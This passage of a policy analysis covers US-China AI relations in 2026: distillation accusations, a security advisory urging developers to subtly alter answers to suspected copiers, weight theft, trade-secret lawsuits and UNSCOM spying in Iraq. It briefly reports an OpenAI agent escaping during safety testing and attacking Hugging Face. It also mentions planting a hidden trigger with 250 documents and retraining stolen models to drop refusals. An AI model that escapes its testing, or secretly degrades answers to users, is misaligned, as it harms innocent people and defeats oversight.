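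The charge of double standards has some merit, because American developers trained their models on material from the internet, often without its creators' permission. Just Security calls this an obvious counterargument that supporters of sanctions have to answer. One possible answer is that the Chinese companies used false accounts and kept coming back after developers had blocked them, though writers whose books ended up in training data may not find that difference very important.

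Theft is the hardest accusation to prove in law. Distillation copies answers that a developer has sold to a customer, and Just Security considers it a novel question whether such answers can be trade secrets. Breach of contract is easier to prove, since American developers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Using fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions might also count as unauthorised access under American computer crime law. But prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to court, which is one reason Just Security prefers sanctions. It suggests that the sanctions order Obama signed in April 2015 might already cover distillation, though it would prefer a new order written for the purpose.

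The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique. A developer can, for example, distil its own large model into a smaller one without harming anyone. The agencies object to copying a competitor's model without permission and on a huge scale.

Americans also disagreed about how much the copying mattered. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In July 2026 he wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and accused the leading American labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Someone can believe that the copying happened and still oppose restrictions on Chinese models.

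Sacks had a point about the labs' interests. Chinese models account for about 60% of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. CTV News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models. These two companies are the most able to detect distillation, and they gain if the government punishes it. Their interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but not a reason to assume that they invented the accounts and requests.

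How the United States classifies the copying also affects how much trust is lost. If most companies would use distillation when they were behind, it might occur under 70% of trustworthy governments and 90% of untrustworthy ones. In the trust model, discovering it would then lower an American estimate of 0.7 to about 0.64, a slightly larger drop than ordinary spying would cause. But if American officials see it as state-backed theft, which a trustworthy government would usually stop, the earlier figures of 20% and 80% might be closer, and trust would fall to 0.37. The claim that the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness" therefore matters more for later agreements than the number of copied answers.

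### Altering answers to spoil the copy

The advisory recommends that American developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying, so that the copier gains less. Developers usually close the account instead, but Anthropic found that other accounts replaced closed ones within hours. Subtle changes are harder to evade because the copier doesn't know which answers to discard. Anthropic was already developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

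Some changes would be mild, such as leaving out part of the reasoning. Others could insert errors that the copier's model would then learn, which would be sabotage similar to the data poisoning that Corn and Jensen considered.

A developer has a better excuse than a government would, because it is protecting its own product against customers who have broken its terms, and they can avoid the damage if they stop copying. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also gave the advice in public, so Chinese companies had fair warning. The agencies say some of these companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

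But the NSA is an intelligence agency, so its involvement makes it harder to present the practice as a private company's self-defence. If a Chinese developer found planted errors in its model, Beijing could reasonably hold the US government partly responsible. Chinese developers who come to expect planted errors may also suspect sabotage when a model fails for ordinary reasons.

The damage could spread well beyond the copier. Resellers mix copying with unrelated requests, so some altered answers would probably go to people who had done nothing wrong. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so an error planted in one could end up in a product sold by an American company.

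Altered answers could also interfere with safety testing. An outside tester sends a model large numbers of difficult questions and records the answers, which looks very much like distillation. If developers secretly change the answers they give to customers they suspect of copying, a Chinese tester could not be sure it had examined the model everyone else uses. Openly refusing to answer would be a weaker defence against copying, but it wouldn't create that doubt.

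### Sanctions threats before the September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, in Bessent's view, there would be no such discussions if China were ahead in the technology. This suggests that copying could endanger talks even without accusations of theft. If copying helped Chinese companies close the gap, American officials who were willing to talk while the US was ahead might lose interest.

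By July analysts saw a more immediate danger in possible Chinese retaliation. Bessent had threatened sanctions, and Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download. In response, Beijing was considering limiting overseas users' access to its models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, warned that retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the leaders' meeting planned for September. He said the outcome would depend on how many companies the United States targeted and how it punished them.

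Beijing could have hurt American companies by limiting access to the Chinese models they rely on, but restricting exports of critical minerals was a stronger option. Just Security points out that China had restricted such exports before and that the United States has little capacity to process some of these minerals itself. It therefore recommends raising the pressure in stages, with clear conditions for lifting each penalty. It also recommends an exception for safety talks in the first stage, so that putting a company on a trade blacklist does not accidentally cut it off from discussions about dangerous AI.

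On 3 September, Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while treating China's progress as a threat, and Beijing for not publicly explaining what it wanted from the dialogue. Xiao also worried about a cycle of retaliation, and cited a claim in a Chinese government database that Claude had a back door. Xiao's recommendations included avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The three agencies published their advisory five days later.

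### The talks go ahead

The dialogue went ahead despite the advisory. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI and described their wider trade consultations as candid and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the AI discussion took place within those consultations.

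Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of the AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its emphasis on regular contact between officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they "didn't get into the definition". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a more specific understanding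 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is the American account. A headline from the Chinese news site Caixin says Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

It is unclear whether officials held the dialogue due in November separately from the leaders' meeting. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reports by BigGo Finance and AsiaOne describe what the leaders discussed but do not mention a session between officials. On 24 November, in an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still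 described the next round as scheduled for that month.

### Why the accusations did not stop the talks

The talks faced an easier test than it appears. Triolo had warned of retaliation for punishment, but the United States seems to have imposed few penalties before the September summit. On 3 September Xiao still described sanctions as something Bessent had suggested, and the advisory recommended defences for American companies, not penalties for Chinese ones. The talks therefore survived accusations and threats, but they might have failed if the United States had imposed blocking sanctions on Alibaba.

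Both governments also had other reasons to keep meeting. They were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and in September they extended a trade truce by two months. Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations probably protected them, because walking out over distillation would have risked the trade negotiations too. The same arrangement could endanger the AI talks if the trade relationship collapses, just as the 2015 cyber dialogue lapsed when trade relations worsened.

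Bessent also did not seem to think copying threatened the American lead. On the day the agencies published the advisory, he said of the Chinese, "they can never get ahead of us". The administration might have been less relaxed about the talks if it had believed distillation was about to give China the lead.

An accident in July may also have helped. During safety testing, an OpenAI agent escaped and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a model from Z.AI to contain the attack because safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Xiao cites the episode as evidence that the two countries need to cooperate. About seven weeks later, the advisory accused Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

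These explanations all fit the events, and one year is too little evidence to tell which mattered most. The events do show that official talks can continue even after a state loudly accuses a rival's companies of theft just before a summit. The American indictments of 2014 did not prevent the 2015 pledge either.

### What a binding agreement would still need

The September agreement requires little of either government. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". The two governments also do not consistently use the same name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement on "artificial intelligence".

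EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A commentary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on a conversation with someone involved in the negotiations and listed similar gaps. It called for the governments to decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they fail to.

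Even with those details, the channel would not limit what either country builds. It would also rely on each government to report its own companies' failures, and nobody would check. In Kydd's terms, joining is a weak signal because a government gives up almost nothing by doing it. Using the channel would reveal more, because a government that promptly told its rival about an escaped model would be admitting a weakness the rival might exploit. The first serious incident will therefore be a better test of intentions than either summit was.

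The two governments disagree about how far any rules should go. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not let strong regulations suppress the technology. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These differences would hinder a treaty even if no Chinese company had copied an American model.

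Distillation also makes it harder for countries to agree to test each other's models. A binding agreement on dangerous models would probably require each country to let outsiders test what its developers had built, but the more freely a foreign tester can question a model, the more useful the answers are for copying it. American developers who believe that Chinese companies have already extracted billions of tokens will be reluctant to offer such access, and Chinese developers may now distrust the answers they receive. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, largely avoids this problem because each country can run the tests on its own models, though each would then have to trust the other's results.

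Developers might also respond to copying by keeping their best models private for longer. That would protect their investment, but rivals would know even less about the developers' progress. Just Security suggests lifting sanctions in return for verifiable commitments to stop distillation and dismantle the networks of false accounts. American developers could check part of such a commitment from their own records, without inspecting anything in China, but they would still have trouble telling whether a new network of resellers belonged to a company that had made the commitment.

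Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The reports from Shenzhen mentioned tariffs and the trade truce as topics for that meeting, but did not mention a draft agreement on AI.

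## Stolen model weights and secrets that leave with staff

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. A thief inside a laboratory's network can also take unreleased models, which outsiders cannot distil. Laboratories also lose secrets when employees move to a competitor and take files, or just what they know, with them.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Disputes over departing staff are much more common, and several have reached court.

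### Why nobody can return stolen weights

A model's weights are a computer file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and the thief can make further copies at almost no cost.

A government that had stolen a model could promise to delete it, but no inspector could establish that it had not kept another copy. Other countries could confirm by satellite that the Soviet Union was demolishing its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Models are also hard to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already copied them widely.

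The developer also loses control over how people use the stolen model. It cannot close accounts, watch for misuse or correct faults when a copy runs on someone else's chips, and the thief can retrain that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Theft also erases the developer's lead. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. It could spend six of those months on safety tests and still release first. It could also use the lead to bargain, for example by offering the rival access to the model in return for a joint limit on training. Once the rival has the weights, it could release the model while the lab is still testing, and it would have no reason to make concessions for access.

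One theft would not erase the whole lead. The developer would still have its chips, staff and methods, and might finish a better model within months, so a rival would have to keep stealing to stay level. A rival with a fifth as many chips could also run only about a fifth as many copies of the stolen model.

Losing this bargaining position may matter more for later talks than any loss of trust, since most governments would probably copy a rival's best model if they could.

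### What developers and governments have confirmed

The confirmed leaks of weights involve weaker models. LLaMA was well behind the best models when it leaked. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

In 2023 a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum. According to the *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. The company had told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

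In April 2026 testimony, Lohn described recruitment, smuggled chips and distillation, but no theft of frontier weights. The September advisory on distillation did not allege one either. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a victim may not detect a theft or, as OpenAI showed in 2023, may not announce it.

The motive for theft is also growing. Lohn argues that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that the best models now give their owners an advantage in finding software flaws. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so Lohn thinks China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Withholding a dangerous model from the public makes it harder to distil, but also gives rivals more reason to steal it.

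### Five levels of security

Most discussion of how to protect weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
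| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

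Companies have since adopted parts of this scheme or something similar. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protection at about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

These standards are voluntary. Lohn told Congress that few laws require AI companies to secure their systems, and that the new California and New York laws set only general requirements. Lohn wants specific federal rules for companies with large revenues or computing budgets. If Congress does not pass them, the government's cybersecurity agency might be able to issue directives, as American transport officials have done for pipelines and railways.

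Better security is one of the few ways a lab can help itself while keeping later cooperation possible. It protects the lab's lead without harming a rival or hiding where the chips are. But it would also make the lab's progress harder for rivals to see, which is a drawback under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Whether a thief has less reason to attack

Weak security might even reduce the danger of war. Delaney notes that a country has reason to sabotage its rival's AI mainly if it expects to fall far behind. A country that can keep stealing the leader's weights, even after AI has begun to speed up AI development, may never fall far behind and so may have no need to attack.

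RAND's race model partly supports this. In the earlier example, a country needed to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. If theft raised the value of second place from 40 to 80, the gain from racing alone would fall from 12 to 4, and the country would need to be only about 27% sure.

Delaney counters that China might remain uncompetitive even with identical models because it has less computing power. A stolen model may also be hard to trust. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and thinks Chinese officials already worry about what foreign developers put into their models. A cautious government might study a stolen model but keep it out of its weapons and AI research.

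Parity through theft would also be fragile. If the leader fixed its security, the follower would soon face the gap it had feared, and might have little time to decide what to do. The arithmetic also leaves out the risk that each theft would give another party a powerful model, possibly without its safeguards. An agreement to share models could narrow the gap just as well, and the leader could ask for limits in return.

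### The Google engineer and the Chinese start-up

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets for use in China involved data-centre technology rather than model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google. The pages described the data centres where Google trains and runs its models, including the company's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

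In mid-2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, saying he planned to help China match the international level of computing power.

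Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, the judge, Vince Chhabria, had said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

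In August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all the espionage counts. None of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to have government ties, and nothing at the trial indicated that he meant to give the secrets to an official. The judge found that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But the thefts came earlier, and at a hearing reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

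The theft convictions stood, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and about $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026).

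Prosecutors had therefore "proved a theft and did not prove a state", as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* put it. An engineer could steal designs to start a company whether or not Beijing would keep an agreement, so the theft alone should hardly change American trust in Beijing. The talent programme is a reason for some suspicion because it rewards people who bring useful knowledge to China, but that doesn't show that Beijing ordered the theft.

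The American government still treated the case as a matter between states. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had invested in it, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

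Trump and Xi still discussed AI guardrails in Shenzhen a month after the sanctions. That is mildly encouraging, but the sanctions targeted a start-up and an incubator, and Beijing would care far more about sanctions on Alibaba.

### Waymo's case against Uber

In disputes over departing staff, the victim usually has to show that an employee took something and connect the theft to the new employer. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, came closer than most to making that connection when it sued Uber in February 2017.

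Waymo accused Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, of taking about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a self-driving truck company. Uber bought that company within months and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work. After Waymo sued, a judge barred him from working on the disputed sensor technology, and Uber fired him.

The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's secrets. Uber also let an independent expert examine its software. In November 2019 it disclosed that the expert had objected to some functions, which Uber might have to license or redesign. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft in 2020 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

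In May 2023, five years after their bitter lawsuit ended, Uber and Waymo announced that customers would be able to book Waymo's driverless cars through Uber's app. The lawsuit had not prevented a valuable partnership, but Uber had sold its self-driving business in the meantime, so the two no longer competed to build the technology. Their changed interests probably explain the partnership better than any recovery of trust.

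### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleged that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, resigned three days later and took secrets about xAI's chatbot, Grok, intending to bring them to OpenAI. According to xAI, Li admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen the secrets and tried to hide the theft.

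A month later xAI sued OpenAI. *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of hiring people to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres quickly. Li's alleged admission was potentially strong evidence against Li, but xAI still had to show what OpenAI had done.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) quotes her as writing that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". xAI then argued that OpenAI had wanted information about how xAI developed Grok and trained its models. Lin permanently dismissed the revised complaint in June.

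Lin reasoned that asking a recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Konduparty (2026) reports that she also found nothing to show that OpenAI's employees knew of any confidential disclosure. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there, that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, and that the suit was part of a campaign by Musk.

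Lin ruled that xAI's complaint did not make an adequate case against OpenAI. There was no trial, so the dismissal does not rule out that xAI secrets reached the company.

### Hiring someone and asking for secrets

A central question in these cases is whether a company only recruited a competitor's engineer or also obtained the competitor's secrets. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the alleged secrets. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid employees from leaving for a competitor.

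An engineer who changes employers may use general skills, such as knowing how to find the fault in a failed training run, but may not hand over the old employer's code or unreleased plans. The new employer is in the wrong if it asks for such material or knowingly uses it. In practice the boundary is unclear, because people cannot forget which experiments failed at their last job, and avoiding those experiments saves a competitor time and money.

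The same distinction affects trust. Nearly every lab recruits from its competitors, so a lab can learn almost nothing about a rival's intentions from its hiring alone. Suppose a lab puts the probability that a rival is trustworthy at 0.7, then discovers that a former employee took files to that rival. If this is twice as likely to happen when the rival is untrustworthy, the probability falls to about 0.54. If the lab instead learns that the rival's managers asked for the files, which might be five times as likely at an untrustworthy lab, the probability falls to about 0.32. A lab that wants to keep a rival's trust therefore has a reason to investigate its own recruits and report what it finds.

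### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleges a wide campaign of corporate espionage by former Apple staff, not just employees taking things on their own (Fortune, 2026). The complaint centres on Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who once led product design for the iPhone. According to The Decoder, Apple claims that Tan encouraged applicants to share details of upcoming products in job interviews. The complaint also names Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer who joined OpenAI in January and allegedly downloaded confidential files. OpenAI denied the allegations.

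More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff was not illegal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had brought documents and OpenAI was using them.

By October the judge had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*.

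OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. The courts have not yet decided whether either company is right.

The case concerns devices more than frontier models, but it shows an advantage that companies have over states. Even if Apple and OpenAI do not trust each other at all, they can rely on a court to preserve evidence and punish a broken undertaking. Uber's independent software expert was a similar safeguard. No court has that power over both the United States and China, so an accusation such as the one against Ding's company leads to sanctions and denials.

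### The recording device at OpenAI

Another case at OpenAI may involve a foreign government. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, with secretly recording meetings. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that executives often discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments in the room where he allegedly installed the device.

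Prosecutors later alleged that he had also copied confidential files and was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They said he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought the engineer's wife and son tickets to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

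No court has tested these claims. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that the original charge was illegal interception, not espionage, and that Alfozan's lawyer looks forward to defending the case. By December prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

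On the day prosecutors announced the charge, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said it underscored "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". That made the case an argument for competing harder. It could as easily be an argument for better security at the labs, because Saudi Arabia is an American partner, not the rival that most worries Washington.

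### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Suspicion can arise between labs even when nobody changes jobs or takes a file. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work.

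OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November he and Alpöge released a stronger result that, unlike OpenAI's, does not need an outside force to make the fluid's speed infinite. This supports the view that they had made serious progress of their own, but does not show what OpenAI knew in September.

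The public evidence isn't enough to settle this. Two groups can reach the same method independently, and a rumour that an approach works can help a competitor even without details. OpenAI could support its denial by letting an outsider examine its records, but this transparency might compromise its security by revealing how its models do mathematics.

The dispute also shows that relations between AI labs are vulnerable, because each lab sells tools that people at or close to its competitors use for research. If those customers suspect that a lab learns from their unpublished work, they may stop using its tools or stop talking about what they are doing. Mathematicians and safety researchers both depend on discussing work before it is published.

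### How staff who move can help

Staff who change labs also carry knowledge that labs would want their rivals to have. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method became a standard way of making chatbots more helpful and less harmful. One of its inventors, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

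Personal ties may also make it easier for rivals to work together. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2025 the two companies tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. That August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing. It probably helped that many of the people involved were former colleagues, although both companies also gained good publicity.

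Former colleagues do not always get on. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction. Staff who change labs also spread ways of making models more powerful as well as ways of making them safer, which can shorten the lead that a careful lab hoped to spend on testing. American antitrust law generally forbids labs from agreeing not to recruit from each other, though each lab can pay its own staff well enough to stay. A lab cannot protect everything its staff know if they do leave.

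Engineers' practical knowledge may become easier to steal without hiring anyone. Lohn points out that a blueprint is of limited use without the experience of the engineers who make it work. Companies are now writing down that experience so that AI agents can use it. An intruder could copy in one theft what a competitor once had to recruit a whole team to learn, but wouldn't gain the personal ties that come from hiring people.

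Ties between American and Chinese labs are harder to maintain. China has used both rewards and coercion to draw researchers home, according to Lohn, and American policies have also driven some away. Lohn recommends that the United States make itself more welcoming to foreign researchers, mainly to keep their talent. Such researchers could also help each side judge the other's intentions. If labs respond to cases like Ding's and Alfozan's by avoiding foreign staff, they may prevent some thefts, but the two countries will have fewer people who understand both and could help them negotiate.

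## Inspection and chip tracking used for spying or advantage

A country allowed to check on a rival can misuse its access. In the 1990s the United States reportedly hid spying equipment inside a UN inspection system in Iraq. China now suspects American companies of hiding unwelcome functions in AI chips and software. If that suspicion lasts, chips may be less useful for verifying a later agreement.

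### What the inspectors achieved in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq complied, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted to one partly because inspectors had traced its imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, reports that a review panel found in March 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone. The panel still wanted answers about most types of weapon, above all biological ones.

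UNSCOM also watched for any attempt by Iraq to restart its weapons programs. From 1993 it installed cameras at weapons plants and laboratories, eventually covering more than 300 sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which let inspectors see distant sites almost live.

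### American antennas in the relay stations

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the Americans who built and maintained the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations and placed some of them near important points in Iraq's military communications network. The antennas intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which aircraft and satellites had trouble picking up. Most of this traffic had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

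UNSCOM's leaders knew about a second operation, in which inspectors used commercial scanners to listen to the radios Iraq used to coordinate hiding weapons. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that American officials confirmed the operation in January 1999. The eavesdropping had a legitimate purpose, but the forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. An American official called any unrelated intelligence "a kind of windfall".

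The United States did not tell either of UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, about the antennas. American officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely. But by May 1997 an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed coded transmissions and suspected an American listening operation in the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked the US National Security Agency to explain it.

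Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials, and the US government neither confirmed nor denied the story about the antennas. Ekeus doubted the story because the relay stations were outdoors and Iraqi technicians kept taking them apart. But American spokesmen, who had earlier denied that the US had planted agents in UNSCOM, declined to repeat that denial.

### The bombing and four years without inspections

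Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. It blocked new inspections in August 1998 and stopped working with UNSCOM at the end of October. It backed down in November under the threat of air strikes, but in mid-December Butler reported that it was still obstructing inspectors. Butler then withdrew them for their safety, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back, but it had not expelled them, and FAIR, an American media watchdog, has criticised later news reports for getting this wrong.

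The choice of targets in Operation Desert Fox supported Iraq's complaint that inspection had helped its enemies. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, counted 49 of about 100 targets as parts of the regime, such as palaces, guards and secret police, and only 13 as weapons or missile facilities.

Most of the detailed press reports about the spying appeared in the following three months. The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and Iraq refused further inspections unless the UN lifted its economic embargo. Apart from brief IAEA visits to check declared nuclear material, no inspectors worked in Iraq until November 2002.

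This was also a loss for American intelligence. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that, after 1998, American agencies had no human sources of their own inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. They relied on old information and on defectors, some of whom were lying, and wrongly concluded that Iraq had rebuilt its arsenal.

### Whether Iraq would have shut them out anyway

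Iraq stopped cooperating before the newspaper stories appeared, so the stories cannot have caused the collapse of inspections. Iraq had hidden weapons and documents since 1991, when there were no American antennas in the relay stations. It also had little to gain from full compliance, since American officials had suggested that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

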